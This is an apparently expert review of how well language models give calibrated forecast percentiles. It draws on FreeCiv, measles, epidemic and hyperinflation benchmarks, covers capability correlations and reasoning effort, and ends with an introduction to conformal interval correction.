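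Eight of the nine families had more than 25% of outcomes above the p75 at 150 turns. For world wonders the figure was 8.2%, so the models' p75s were too high there. The error on wonders was still large, with an average CRPS equivalent to about six wonders, while the gap between the p5 and p95 of the continuations was typically about four. Each family has only about six questions at 150 turns (twelve for the largest), so the figure for any one family is rough.

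### Measles outbreaks from 1928 to 1962

The measles forecasts use weekly case counts that US states reported before the vaccine. Merrill and colleagues assembled 1,339 state-seasons, each containing one state's counts from July to the following June. They showed the models 12 weeks of numbers, from the late-summer low into the early rise, and asked for five percentiles at dates up to 20 weeks later. In the main prompts, they did not tell the models that the numbers were measles cases.

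Lee and colleagues later used these forecasts to test whether the FreeCiv error also occurred with real data. At 20 weeks, an average of 82.3% of outcomes across 28 models were above the p75, and every model exceeded the 25% expected from calibrated forecasts. Resampling the 35 seasons gave a range of 80.2% to 84.3% for the average. The rate was already far above 25% at two weeks.

| Weeks ahead | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
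|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes above p75 | 60.4% | 68.6% | 81.0% | 85.0% | 84.7% | 82.3% |

Telling the models what the numbers represented did not help. On a smaller set of outbreaks that models forecast both ways, 85.5% of outcomes at 20 weeks were above the p75 without a label and 91.8% with one. Models told that the numbers describe an epidemic may predict that it will end sooner, but nobody has tested this.

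How the researchers chose the outbreaks is a more serious concern. They kept only seasons that peaked at 50 or more cases a week, and they used data from the whole season to start each forecast before the peak. A forecaster in 1935 would not have known that a large peak was coming, and should have given some probability to the outbreak dying out. Merrill and colleagues describe the cohort as natural and not selected for severity. The later paper, which shares all three authors, more carefully calls this a selected retrospective task.

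We can put a limit on part of this effect. The cohort covers 56 states and territories over 35 seasons, or 1,960 possible state-seasons, and 1,247 of them have an outcome at 20 weeks. If a forecaster were calibrated over all 1,960 and every outcome above the p75 were among the 1,247, then 25% × 1,960 / 1,247, or 39%, of those outcomes would be above the p75. Leaving out small outbreaks and incomplete records therefore can't produce 82.3%. The effect of the starting week has no such limit, because the researchers chose that week knowing when each peak came.

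Lee and colleagues also call the analysis exploratory. They first suspected that the models' lower quartiles were too high, but the data did not support this overall. They found the error at the p75 while checking other quantiles. Checking several quantiles makes it more likely that an apparent error will turn up by chance, but chance is a poor explanation for errors this large at all 11 dates in the two tables.

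### Are the forecasts too low or too narrow?

Coverage at the p75 alone can't show whether a forecast is too low or its upper half is too narrow. Merrill and colleagues report coverage at the p50 and the p90 for measles at 16 weeks and for an earlier set of FreeCiv questions at their longest horizon.

| | Outcomes below p50 | Outcomes below p90 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 50% | 90% |
| FreeCiv | 44% | 61% |
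| Measles | 10% | 21% |

The FreeCiv questions here are about treasury, territory, population and number of cities, which Merrill and colleagues grouped because they often fall. The treasury, for example, dropped more than 40% from its peak in 91% of the games. On these questions, 39% of outcomes were above the p90, although one would expect few misses above the interval for quantities that often fall.

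Placing these percentages on a normal curve (on the log scale for a right-skewed quantity) gives a rough idea of the size of each error. In FreeCiv, the stated median is at the true 44th percentile, 0.15 standard deviations below the true median. The stated p90 is at the true 61st percentile, 0.28 standard deviations above the true median. The stated median is therefore only slightly low, but the distance from it to the stated p90 is 0.43 standard deviations, about a third of the correct 1.28.

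In measles, the stated median is 1.28 standard deviations too low, and the p90 is 0.48 standard deviations above that median. This gap is about as short as in FreeCiv, but the error in the median is much larger. The next table shows how many outcomes would still be above the p90 if we corrected only one of the two errors.

| | As stated | Median corrected | Upper half lengthened | Both corrected |
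|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeCiv | 39% | 33% | 13% | 10% |
| Measles | 79% | 32% | 50% | 10% |

Lengthening the upper half of the interval nearly fixes the calibration on FreeCiv. On measles, the low median causes more of the miscalibration, but correcting it would still leave three times as many outcomes above the p90 as there should be.

This calculation treats every forecast as having the same error, which can't be true. Forecasts with the correct width but centers that are off by varying amounts could produce the same pooled FreeCiv percentages. The lower quantiles would show whether only the upper half is too short. If so, about 8% of outcomes should be below the p10. If both halves are too short, or the errors in the centers vary, the share should be about 28%. Merrill and colleagues don't report this share. The failed hypothesis about high lower quartiles is some evidence that the problem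 is mainly in the upper half, but it comes from a newer set of FreeCiv questions.

The newer questions also seem to have a larger location error. Between 56% and 69% of outcomes exceeded the models' p75s, so at least that share exceeded their medians. These questions include counts of technologies and captured cities, most of which grow strongly after turn 60. The 90% intervals contained between 22% and 77% of outcomes, depending on the model, and Lee and colleagues point out that either a low center or narrow intervals could cause this low coverage.

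For measles, the direction of the misses doesn't depend on any of these assumptions. At 16 weeks, 79% of outcomes were above the p90. Only 10% were below the p50, so at most 10% were below the p10.

### Why do the same models overestimate rare events?

The low upper quantiles seem to conflict with the overestimates of rare events that Lee and colleagues found in the same games. For FreeCiv events with a 2% chance, the average forecast over all models was 21%. For Micropolis events with an average probability of 1.5%, the models' individual average forecasts ranged from 5 to 30%.

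The selection effect described earlier accounts for much of this. Lee and colleagues also scored a simple forecaster that uses no language model and gives each event the average probability of similar events in the other seven games. Its average forecast on the same rare FreeCiv events was 17%. This forecaster has no tendency to exaggerate rare events, so its forecasts look too high only because of the selection.

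The same forecaster can give upper quantiles that are too low and probabilities for rare events that are too high. Take the forecasts with the correct width and varying centers. To match the FreeCiv coverage at the p50 and p90, the centers would have to be off by a typical 2.8 standard deviations and be slightly low on average. About 39% of outcomes would then be above the stated p90. Suppose we ask this forecaster how likely the quantity is to exceed a level that it actually has a 2% chance of exceeding. The answer is close to zero when the center is far too low, but may be 80% or more when the center is far too high. The average answer is 20%, close to the 21% that the models gave, though the match is partly luck because the questions differ.

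Most of the 300 rare events weren't about upper quantiles. Many concerned governments, peace treaties or civil wars, and only 20 were about whether a quantity such as a civilization's territory would reach a stated value. The models overestimated the probability of those 20 as well. Their average loss was 0.37 bits, while the lowest forecast the scoring allows would lose at most 0.21 bits on an event this rare.

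For events that were not rare, the models' probabilities were too low on average. Lee and colleagues selected 750 FreeCiv events with true probabilities spread evenly from 5 to 95%. The models' average forecast was 31%, against a true average of 50%, while the simple forecaster averaged 48%. The models barely separated likely events from unlikely ones, giving about 26% to events with a 9% chance and 38% to events with a 91% chance. On average, their forecasts were right when a question asked which of two civilizations would be ahead, but 21 to 26 percentage points too low when it asked whether something would happen or a quantity would reach some level. These results fit the low p75s, which also underestimated how much would happen in the rest of the game.

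Grouping events by forecast instead of true probability gives a similar result. Among the same 750 events, those that a model gave less than a 10% chance had an average forecast of 5% and an average true probability of 44%. This exaggerates the error because the set excludes events with a true probability below 5%, for which such low forecasts would have been right.

### Forecasts that are far too high

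Some outcomes fall far below the forecast interval. Merrill and colleagues gave models monthly consumer prices from 12 periods of hyperinflation. For Brazil in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilize prices, but it still extrapolated the trend. Its median forecast was about seven million times the eventual price level.

They found even larger errors when they asked Llama-3.1-405B, an open model from 2024, to continue the daily case counts of simulated epidemics that later declined. The instruction-tuned version had an average CRPS of about 4 × 10¹⁶ cases a day after 210 days, in populations of at most a million people, even with the most extreme series left out. These forecasts came from ten sampled continuations per series, so they show what happens when a model keeps extending a trend, not how it sets a p90 when asked for one.

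Some measles forecasts also overshot. At 16 weeks, the best models had an average CRPS of around 400 cases, while o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and one version of Grok 4.1 were above 100,000. A few bad answers are enough to produce such averages, since a single forecast that was 134 million cases too high would raise the average across 1,339 series by 100,000.

Merrill and colleagues found that 79% of outcomes were above the p90, so the p90 was too high in at most 21% of cases. This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that language models will systematically overshoot in routine measles seasons, if that is meant to describe the typical forecast. The few overshoots dominate the raw CRPS because they are so large. More capable models tend to set higher p90s, which improves their coverage but can worsen their CRPS.

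Suppose the finance officer gets p95s with the same pattern of errors. Most will be somewhat too low, and an occasional one will be absurdly high. The absurdly high ones are easy to spot and discard, but the low ones look like ordinary forecasts and will make the reserve run out.

### Does the pattern extend beyond growing quantities?

Evidence from other subjects is weaker and points in both directions. Hobor and colleagues found that the models they tested had a median estimate of 18.0% on percentage questions from a US health survey, while the median of the true values was 40.3%. They conclude that models fall back on low numbers when unsure about health statistics.

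They support this by comparing the models' estimates with a constant guess of 50%. The models were closer to the truth 97.5% of the time when the true value was below 20%, but only 57.8% of the time when it was above 50%. Much of this gap comes from the comparison itself. Any estimate below 50% beats the constant guess if the true value is 10%, but only an estimate between 50% and 70% does if the true value is 60%. For conditions with a true value above 50%, a model could beat the constant guess only by answering more than 50%, so the models did so in at least 57.8% of those cases. The two medians are better evidence of low guesses.

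Even so, these are single estimates of percentages, which can't exceed 100 and have no heavy tail. They suggest that centers can be too low for quantities that don't grow, but they don't show how often true values were above the upper bounds.

Two studies from the previous section also have conflicting results. In *OpenEstimate*, models tended to overestimate the population statistics, although they erred in both directions on the heavy-tailed company finances. In *BAGEN*, agents mostly underestimated their remaining costs. This second result is the closest evidence to the payroll case, but it concerns the middle of the interval, not the upper bound.

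### Possible explanations

A model might start from the latest value and allow for too little change. Lee and colleagues scored an extreme version of this, a forecast that sets every quantile to the latest value, or to zero for events counted from turn 60. In FreeCiv, its error score was 1.36, worse than every model's. The models averaged 0.65, so they did expect some change. But a forecast that added the typical change from the other games scored 0.07, while the best model scored 0.40, so the models probably allowed for far too little growth.

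Wonders don't fit this explanation. Captured cities, destroyed cities and wonders were all near zero at turn 60, so a model that stayed close to zero would have been too low on all three. But the models were too high on wonders, which means they didn't simply assume that little would happen in the rest of the game.

The models may forecast too low because they extend differences instead of ratios. Suppose measles cases go from 20 to 40 to 80 at four-week intervals. A forecaster who expects cases to keep doubling predicts 1,280 after another 16 weeks, while one who keeps adding the latest increase of 40 predicts 240. If the outbreak kept doubling, the second forecast would be far too low, much as the models' forecasts were. However, adding constant amounts could not overshoot Brazilian prices by a factor of seven million, so the models must extend ratios in at least some of their forecasts.

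A forecaster may also think in differences when setting the width, which produces the mirrored interval from the payroll example. This would make the upper half too short without changing the median, as in FreeCiv. But mirroring would shorten the upper half to a third of its correct length only if the true p90 were about six times the median, which is possible for a treasury but seems unlikely for a number of cities. Mirroring also can't explain the measles medians. Comparing the models' p90/p50 with their p50/p10 would test for mirroring, because equal distances in raw units give a smaller ratio on the upper side.

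The 1,000 continuations start from the full saved game, while the models saw only a report, without a map or the technologies that each civilization was researching. This missing information limits how accurate a forecast can be, but it doesn't by itself make forecasts too low. Someone who knew only the report could set their percentiles further apart, so that across many games 25% of outcomes would still be above the p75.

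Anyone who had seen other games continue past turn 60 would expect rapid growth, which is why the forecast based on other games did so well. The models had no such examples in their prompts, and if they underestimate how quickly civilizations grow, their errors will all be on the same side. The measles case is less clear, because the label gave the models a reason to use what they knew about epidemics, yet the results got worse.

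The random slices in Epstein and colleagues' perception tunnel theory would make misses equally common above and below the interval, on average, if the full distribution is calibrated. If a slice contains a share β of the probability, outcomes would then exceed its p75 at an average rate of 50% minus β/4, which can't be more than 50%. The FreeCiv and measles rates are above 50% at all 11 dates, so the theory can't explain them unless the full distribution is itself too low.

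Underestimated growth explains more of the errors than anything else, including the low medians in measles, the low p75s in FreeCiv and the low probabilities for events that were fairly likely. It doesn't explain the wonders or the huge overshoots.

### Raw answers that could settle the question

Much of the data needed to test these explanations is already public. The ForecastBench-Sim release contains the models' original responses for all three simulations and for measles, along with the outcomes. This is enough to count the outcomes below the p5, p10 or p25 and above the p90 or p95 for each model and type of question. For FreeCiv, counting the outcomes below the p5 and p25 would show whether the forecast ranges don't extend far enough in both directions or only upward.

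Micropolis would be the best place to test the growth explanation. It has 600 percentile questions per model, with 1,000 outcomes for each, and its quantities change much less than those in FreeCiv. A forecast that repeated the latest value scored 0.059 there, not far behind the models' average of 0.039. If outcomes in Micropolis are above the p90 about as often as below the p10, growth probably explains the lopsided misses in FreeCiv. If most misses are still above the interval, the models have a more general problem with upper quantiles. Lee and colleagues haven't published the number of misses on either side.

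Counting the misses on each side in the interval studies would require only the two bounds and the true value for each question. Hobor and colleagues link to a public code repository. If it includes the models' answers, a few lines of code could count how many true values fall above and below the 95% intervals. The salary questions would be the most useful, since salaries are right-skewed and closer to the payroll case than turns in a game or weeks of an epidemic.

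## Do more capable models give better upper quantiles?

In FreeCiv and on measles, more capable models gave p90s with coverage closer to 90%. But the same models scored worse at long horizons, probably because some of their p90s were far too high. In a later benchmark from the same research group, however, more capable models scored better in FreeCiv.

Both studies measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that the research group Epoch AI estimates from a model's results on many public benchmarks. Merrill and colleagues ranked 29 models, with ECI scores from 114 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) to 155 (Claude Opus 4.6), by ECI and by forecast score, and compared the two rankings. The rank correlation is +1 if the rankings match and −1 if one reverses the other, so a negative value means that more capable models forecast worse, though it doesn't show how much worse.

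### Quantities that grow fast and then fall

Merrill and colleagues asked about six quantities in FreeCiv and scored the answers with the CRPS. The correlation with ECI was +0.67 at 30 turns ahead and −0.42 at 210 turns ahead. The 95% interval for the second figure only just excludes zero, running from −0.72 to −0.02. The researchers computed it by resampling the 28 models and keeping the questions fixed, so it doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of questions. The questions appear to come from just 11 games, according to an earlier paper on the benchmark by Lee and colleagues (June 2026), so a few unusual games could shift the result by more than the interval indicates.

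At 210 turns, more capable models did worse on the four quantities that often fall: treasury (correlation −0.46), territory (−0.36), population (−0.12) and number of cities (−0.10). They did slightly better on the number of technologies (+0.22), which can't fall, and on the overall score (+0.12), which rarely falls for long. Only the treasury correlation is statistically significant individually. The correlation for the four falling quantities together was −0.50. Without the treasury it was −0.26, which could easily be chance.

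Treasuries fell much further than the models expected. In the June paper, about half of the treasury outcomes 180 to 210 turns ahead were below the stated p10, where 10% should have been. This partly answers the previous section's question of whether these FreeCiv forecasts were too short only in their upper half. Even if the other three quantities had exactly 10% of outcomes below the p10, the four together would have 20%. The misses were therefore on both sides, which would happen if the intervals were too narrow overall or their centers were off in both directions.

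To find out what causes the negative correlation, Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics in which daily infections grew, then fell after a public-health measure. The models saw the first 60 days as unlabeled numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. More capable models did worse, with a correlation of −0.62. The correlation was +0.61 on series that grew by a constant amount and then dropped, and +0.70 when the drop was permanent. (The first of these two results is given as +0.52 in an appendix and described as null elsewhere, but it is never reported as negative.) A sudden drop is therefore not enough to make more capable models do worse.

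The type of growth limits how far a forecaster can overshoot by extending a trend. A series that climbs steadily from 0 to 60 in 60 days will reach 270 after another 210 days if the trend continues, which is 4.5 times its day-60 value. A series that grows by 5% a day will be about 28,000 times its day-60 value by then. If both series instead fall back to their day-60 values, a forecaster who extended the trends will be too high by those same factors.

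The experiment lacks a series that grows exponentially and doesn't break. Merrill and colleagues expect no correlation between capability and performance on such a series, but their short-range results suggest a positive one. More capable models did better at 30 turns in FreeCiv and at two weeks on measles, before most of the declines. These models may put more weight on continued growth, which helps while the growth lasts.

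The real data gave similar results, apart from influenza.

| Data | How far ahead | Correlation with ECI |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | 30 to 210 days | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US metropolitan areas, from December 2005 | 36 months | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 |
| Measles, 1,339 state-seasons | 2 weeks | +0.64 |
| Measles, 1,339 state-seasons | 16 weeks | −0.42 |
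| Influenza, 50 recent US series | All horizons | +0.14 |
| Influenza, severe US epidemics, 1919 to 1951 | All horizons | +0.22 |

The researchers chose the first three datasets because they knew the growth had ended. The results therefore show how models perform when a trend breaks, but not how often trends break, so the finance officer can't use them to choose a model for a new project. Selection affects the measles data less, although the researchers picked each starting week knowing when the peak came.

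Before testing either disease, Merrill and colleagues predicted that the trigger would be fast growth followed by a break. They attribute the influenza result to influenza's milder growth, with a typical overshoot of only about three times even in the most explosive historical epidemics. That fits their theory, but the historical comparison included only seven models, too few to detect a moderate correlation in either direction.

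Several of the 28 models are closely related, such as three sizes of GPT-5, so they are not independent cases. With only the most capable model from each of 16 release lines, the correlation was stronger, at −0.68 in FreeCiv and −0.53 on measles. Among the ten OpenAI models, it was −0.80 for the four falling FreeCiv quantities. The measles correlation is less robust and shrank to −0.20 without the three Mistral models, which have fairly low ECI scores and forecast well.

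### Size and post-training in Llama 3.1

Models with higher ECI scores also tend to be newer, and their developers have trained them differently. Merrill and colleagues compared four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 to separate the effects of size and post-training. They used a base model and a post-trained model at each of two sizes, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. A base model only predicts text, and post-training is the further training that turns it into an assistant.

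Base models often ignore instructions, so the researchers didn't ask for percentiles. They gave each model the numbers from 100 new simulated epidemics and let it continue each series ten times. The table shows the CRPS at 210 days. The trimmed mean leaves out the top and bottom tenth of the series.

| Model | Trimmed mean CRPS | Median CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, base | 3,100 | 190 |
| 70 billion, post-trained | 1.1 million | 230 |
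| 405 billion, base | 67,000 | 680 |
| 405 billion, post-trained | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 23,000 |

Larger size and post-training each made the forecasts worse, and the two together made them worse than either alone. In the smaller model, post-training barely changed the median but multiplied the CRPS by at least ten on 41% of the series. In the larger model, post-training multiplied the CRPS by at least ten on 63% of the series and made the median 34 times as large. None of these effects appeared at 16 days, when post-training hadn't multiplied the CRPS by ten on any of the epidemics.

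On series with steady linear growth, the larger models did at least as well as the smaller ones, and post-training made little difference. But these series never dropped, so the comparison changes both the type of growth and whether there is a break. Post-training includes several steps, such as instruction tuning and safety training, and Meta doesn't release the versions in between. The experiment can't show which step is responsible, or whether the same thing happens when someone asks for a p90.

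### Better coverage and worse scores

Splitting the CRPS by quantile shows which quantiles the more capable models score worse on. The table gives the correlation between ECI and the quality of each model's p90s, measured first by pinball loss and then by coverage. A positive correlation for coverage means that more outcomes fell below the p90s of more capable models, which brought their coverage closer to the correct 90%.

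| | FreeCiv | Measles |
|---|---|---|
| Pinball loss of the p90, short range | +0.78 | +0.63 |
| Pinball loss of the p90, long range | −0.57 | −0.44 |
| Coverage of the p90, long range | +0.53 | +0.54 |

The short range is 30 turns in FreeCiv and 2 weeks for measles, and the long range is 210 turns and 16 weeks. The correlations for the p10 changed much less. Coverage at the p10 was almost uncorrelated with ECI in FreeCiv (+0.01) and only weakly correlated with it on measles (+0.20).

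Merrill and colleagues conclude that more capable models raise the upper tail and leave the lower tail unchanged. In FreeCiv the median must have risen too, because the distance from the p10 to the p50 grew with ECI nearly as consistently (+0.70) as the distance from the p50 to the p90 (+0.75).

They attribute the worse scores to the many ordinary cases in which the outcome stays near the median, far below the raised p90. But a calibrated p90 is above nine outcomes in ten, so an outcome below it is not in itself evidence of an error. On measles, 79% of outcomes exceeded the p90, so raising every p90 slightly would have lowered the average pinball loss. More capable models could therefore score worse only by raising the wrong p90s or by raising some of them far too much. Pinball loss at the p90 weights each unit below the outcome nine times as heavily as each unit above it, so the loss grows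 only if the increases above the outcomes total more than nine times those below.

A few enormous p90s can cause this. Suppose the finance officer tests two models on 100 projects like the payroll system, each with a true p90 of 360 (all figures in thousands). The older model gives 200 every time. The newer one gives the correct 360 on 99 projects and 100,000 on the remaining one.

| | Older model | Newer model |
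|---|---|---|
| Costs above the stated p90 | 24% | 9.9% |
| Average pinball loss, raw scale | 57 | 147 |
| Average pinball loss, log scale | 0.214 | 0.181 |
| Average Brier score for costs above 200 | 0.205 | 0.185 |

The newer model is better on every row except the raw pinball loss, where one bad forecast out of 100 more than triples its loss. (The Brier scores assume that its other percentiles are correct.)

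Ranking the models limits how much one terrible model can affect the correlation. But each model's score is still an average over its own forecasts, so a few terrible forecasts can put a generally good model near the bottom of the ranking.

### Opposite rankings from the same forecasts

On the four falling FreeCiv quantities, more capable models did worse by CRPS (a correlation of −0.51) but better by the Brier score (+0.50). To compute the Brier score, Merrill and colleagues used the same forecast percentiles to calculate the probability that each quantity would exceed its median outcome. More capable models also did better on separate yes/no questions about the same games (+0.45).

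For measles at 16 weeks, the choice of threshold does not explain why the Brier score and the CRPS disagree. More capable models had better Brier scores at all nine thresholds the researchers tried, which ranged from a level that 10% of outcomes stayed below to one that 90% stayed below. The correlations between capability and Brier performance were between +0.28 and +0.55, while the correlation for CRPS performance was −0.40 on this set of 28 models.

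The extra loss in the CRPS must come from thresholds that the sweep left out, most likely those far above the outcomes. Suppose a model gives a p75 of 300 cases and a p90 of 100,000, and 200 cases occur. If we interpolate linearly between the two percentiles, the predicted chance of exceeding a threshold falls from 25% at 300 cases to 10% at 100,000, so the Brier score at each threshold in this range is at most about 0.06. But the range contains nearly 100,000 thresholds, which together add about 3,240 to the CRPS.

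Merrill and colleagues recommend that evaluators use the CRPS, the log score, or Brier scores at a range of upper-tail thresholds. But in their own sweep, the Brier score did not reveal the problem even at the threshold that only one outcome in ten exceeded, so an evaluator using Brier scores would need thresholds that almost no outcome reaches.

They don't report a CRPS calculated on the logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes for the full set of models, which would show how much of the reversal depends on a few huge overshoots. In the Llama experiment they took the logarithm of the CRPS itself, and size and post-training still made each other's effects worse. But that CRPS was already calculated in raw units, so taking its logarithm doesn't measure the forecast errors as ratios.

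On measles, a log-scale score could well favor more capable models. Most p90s there were too low, more capable models came closer, and a p90 that is a thousand times too high adds only about 0.7 to the log-scale pinball loss. The measles answers are public, so anyone could check this. On the simulated epidemics, the reversal would probably remain under such a score, at least for Llama. The larger model's median CRPS rose 34-fold with post-training, so its typical forecast got worse, not just a few extreme ones.

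Qin and Andriushchenko score intervals on the log scale but do not compare the scores with ECI. Newer generations from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally covered more of the true values than older ones. The log interval score, which also accounts for interval width, did not always improve. GPT-5.1 scored clearly better than the newer GPT-5.4, although their coverage was about the same (74.6% for GPT-5.1 and 75.3% for GPT-5.4).

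### What happened when models knew the subject

In most of these tests, the models received only numbers. A forecaster who knows the numbers are COVID-19 cases has good reason to expect a peak, so Merrill and colleagues repeated the tests with labels.

A general warning that "the current trend may or may not continue" made little difference on COVID-19 or hyperinflation and weakened the negative correlation on house prices to −0.26. The effect of naming the subject varied widely. Giving the country and starting date raised the correlation on COVID-19 from −0.49 to +0.39. Naming the subject raised the correlation by 0.86 on house prices, making it positive, and by only 0.24 on the simulated epidemics, but didn't change it on hyperinflation.

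The COVID-19 result may reflect memorization more than judgement. A model given the country and the date can reproduce the later case count from its training data, and a more capable model has probably memorized more of that data. The same concern applies to house prices after 2005.

A vaguer label on the measles data avoids this problem. It described the series as a communicable disease, without naming the disease, the state or the year. With this label, the correlation at 20 weeks went from −0.50 to −0.08. Yet in the later comparison described in the previous section, outcomes exceeded the p75 even more often when the data were labeled. The possible explanation given there, that models predict an earlier end when the data are labeled, would fit both results. Their upper quantiles would then be lower, which would improve the raw score by removing some huge overshoots but worsen coverage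 by leaving even more outcomes above the p75.

To check whether the models lacked the relevant knowledge about hyperinflation, the researchers asked four models what was happening to the country's economy during each of the 12 episodes. The models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers. Both misses were about Indonesia from 1993 to 1997, where the models correctly described the boom before the collapse. Even GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest model, identified all 12 crises.

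Merrill and colleagues see this as a gap between the information models have and the information they use. The Brazilian forecast in the previous section is a good example, since the model's output mentioned a possible currency reform but still extended the trend. The 46 correct answers are weaker evidence, because they show that models could identify a country as having high inflation, which is obvious from the prices. The forecast depends on when the inflation ended, which the question didn't cover.

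### A later benchmark with the opposite result

In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee and colleagues found that more capable models gave better percentile forecasts in all three simulations. The correlation with ECI was +0.59 in FreeCiv, +0.82 in Micropolis and +0.75 for the Starsim epidemics. In FreeCiv it was positive at every date. The main text doesn't discuss the earlier result, although Merrill, Lee and Karger worked on both papers.

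The two FreeCiv tests differ in many ways.

| | Merrill and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with ECI | −0.42 at 210 turns ahead | +0.59 over all dates |
| Models | 28, ECI 114 to 155 | 24, ECI 130 to 162 |
| Furthest date | 210 turns ahead | 150 turns ahead |
| Games | Apparently 11 | 8 |
| Outcomes per question | 1 | 1,000 |
| Treasury questions | Yes | No |
| Highest percentile | p90 | p95 |
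| Scaling before averaging | None stated | Typical range of outcomes for each type of question |

The shorter horizon can't be the whole explanation, because the earlier test already had a correlation of −0.36 at 150 turns. The scaling can't be the whole explanation either. Without scaling, treasuries can dominate the average because they run to hundreds or thousands of gold pieces, while city counts are usually below 40. But when Merrill and colleagues scaled the scores for the four falling quantities in one check, the correlation was still −0.49.

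The choice of questions looks more important. Of the 300 questions in the later test, 240 ask about technologies or count events, such as captured cities and completed wonders. These numbers normally can't fall. Only 45 questions concern population, territory or number of cities, and none concern the treasury. In the earlier test, four of the six question types involved quantities that often fall, and the correlation was slightly positive for the other two. When most quantities rise, a model that expects more growth will usually do better, especially since the p75s in the later test were generally too low.

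Luck may also have affected the results. With one outcome per question, every model is scored against the same events. If cities happened to fall more often than usual in those 11 games, all the models with high p90s would score worse, and testing more models wouldn't correct for that. Averaging over 1,000 continuations removes this kind of luck within each game, but the average still covers only eight games, each with one starting point.

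The newest models may also simply be better. Seven models in the later test have ECI scores above 155, the maximum in the earlier one. Merrill and colleagues argue that their effect doesn't disappear at the top of the range, but the newest models didn't exist when they ran their test.

The epidemic results are harder to reconcile, because both papers simulated diseases that spread quickly and then died down, yet the correlations were −0.62 and +0.75. But the prompts were very different. In Starsim, the prompts gave the region's population (5,000), how easily the disease spread, and the fact that recovered people were immune. The models had to forecast new infections over a period, and these can't exceed the number of people not yet infected. In one example, cumulative infections rose from 225 to 431 in five days. At that rate, they would pass 5,000 by day 40, so the models had enough information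 to tell that the growth couldn't continue. In the earlier test, the models saw unlabeled numbers and forecast daily infections long after the peak.

More capable models may therefore forecast growth well when they know what limits it and overshoot when they don't. Lee and colleagues could help test this by reporting the correlation separately for the 45 questions about quantities that often fall. About nine models also appear in both FreeCiv tests, so comparing their rankings would show how much the results depend on the questions instead of the models. Even then, the positive correlations are for scores that combine five percentiles, and the later paper doesn't report whether more capable models had better p75s or p95s.

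### Does more reasoning help?

In the earlier FreeCiv test, the 11 models that reasoned by default had a stronger negative correlation than the full set, −0.56 against −0.42. That test compared different models, but Merrill and colleagues ran three models twice on 300 labeled measles series, once with extended reasoning and once with little or none. Extended reasoning changed the average CRPS at 16 weeks by between −22 and +4 cases, on scores of roughly 520 to 630. GPT-5.1 improved more at 8 and 12 weeks, by about 44 cases. Reasoning therefore neither caused nor solved the problem at long range.

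The results of two interval studies differ on the effect of reasoning effort. Qin and Andriushchenko gave models background text for each news question and varied the reasoning setting. The table shows the coverage of the 90% intervals alongside ECI scores from Merrill and colleagues.

| Model | ECI | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 150 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
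| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 147 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153 | 63.1% | Not available | 65.0% |

Claude Opus 4.5 gained seven points, which is more than chance would usually produce with 1,000 questions. Its log interval score also improved, from 7.45 to 6.74, so it didn't increase coverage just by making its intervals excessively wide. The changes for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro could be noise. ECI also predicts coverage poorly in this small group, since Gemini 3 Pro has the highest ECI score and the lowest coverage.

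Hobor and colleagues found no consistent benefit from more reasoning effort on their population statistics. When all the reasoning models were pooled, coverage didn't change significantly between low, medium and high effort, although the intervals became wider relative to the estimates. Model size mattered more. GPT-5.2 covered 20.0% of the true values, and a smaller GPT-5 model covered 14.8%. This is in addition to the large gap between Claude Opus and Claude Haiku described earlier. Size means the developer's product tier, because the companies don't publish parameter counts.

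The kind of question may explain the disagreement. More reasoning can help a model weigh the background text on a news question, but it can't supply a health statistic that the model never learned. Claude Opus 4.5 had a median error of about 23% on the population statistics at every effort level, but GPT-5.2's median error fell from 71% at low effort to 39% at medium.

Unanswered questions also distort the comparison. DeepSeek's reasoning model used up its token budget at low effort and gave no usable answer to 89% of the questions. Its median error on the rest was 6%. At high effort it answered everything, and the error rose to 24%. The pattern was weaker for Gemini 3 Pro, whose error was 16% when it left about a fifth of the questions unanswered and 21% when it answered them all. The low-effort scores therefore cover an easier set of questions, which would hide some of any benefit from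 more reasoning. Comparing effort levels only on the questions that a model answered at every level would remove this bias.

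## Can the intervals be corrected?

Anyone who has enough past questions with known answers can bring a language model's overall coverage close to its target. It is much less clear whether the usual corrections fix the upper quantiles, because none of the language-model studies below separately counts the outcomes that fell above and below the corrected intervals.

### Learning a correction from past questions

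The best-known method is conformal adjustment, which widens new intervals by an amount calculated from past errors. Suppose the finance officer has a model's 90% intervals for the costs of nine finished projects, and only five contained the actual cost.

| Project | 90% interval | Actual cost | Distance outside | Ratio outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 to 90 | 70 | −20 | 0.78 |
| B | 100 to 250 | 300 | 50 | 1.20 |
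| C | 20 to 60 | 25 | −5 | 0.80 |
| D | 60 to 150 | 135 | −15 | 0.90 |
| E | 200 to 500 | 620 | 120 | 1.24 |
| F | 30 to 80 | 160 | 80 | 2.00 |
| G | 80 to 200 | 74 | 6 | 1.08 |
| H | 50 to 120 | 110 | −10 | 0.92 |
| I | 150 to 400 | 380 | −20 | 0.95 |

If the cost was inside the interval, the distance is negative, and its size is the gap between the cost and the nearer bound. The ratio is either the cost divided by the upper bound or the lower bound divided by the cost, whichever is larger.

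The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has three steps:

1. Sort the n distances from smallest to largest.
2. Take the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With nine projects this is the ninth, which is 120.
3. Subtract this amount from the lower bound of each new interval and add it to the upper bound.

If the model gives 60 to 250 for the payroll project, the corrected interval is −60 to 370. If the officer uses ratios instead of differences, the ninth value is 2, so the officer halves the lower bound and doubles the upper one, giving 30 to 500. The first correction came from the largest project, and the second from the project with the worst relative error.

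The method works because, if the payroll project is like the nine old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten, so it has a 90% chance of not being the largest. This argument doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution or on how the model produced its intervals.

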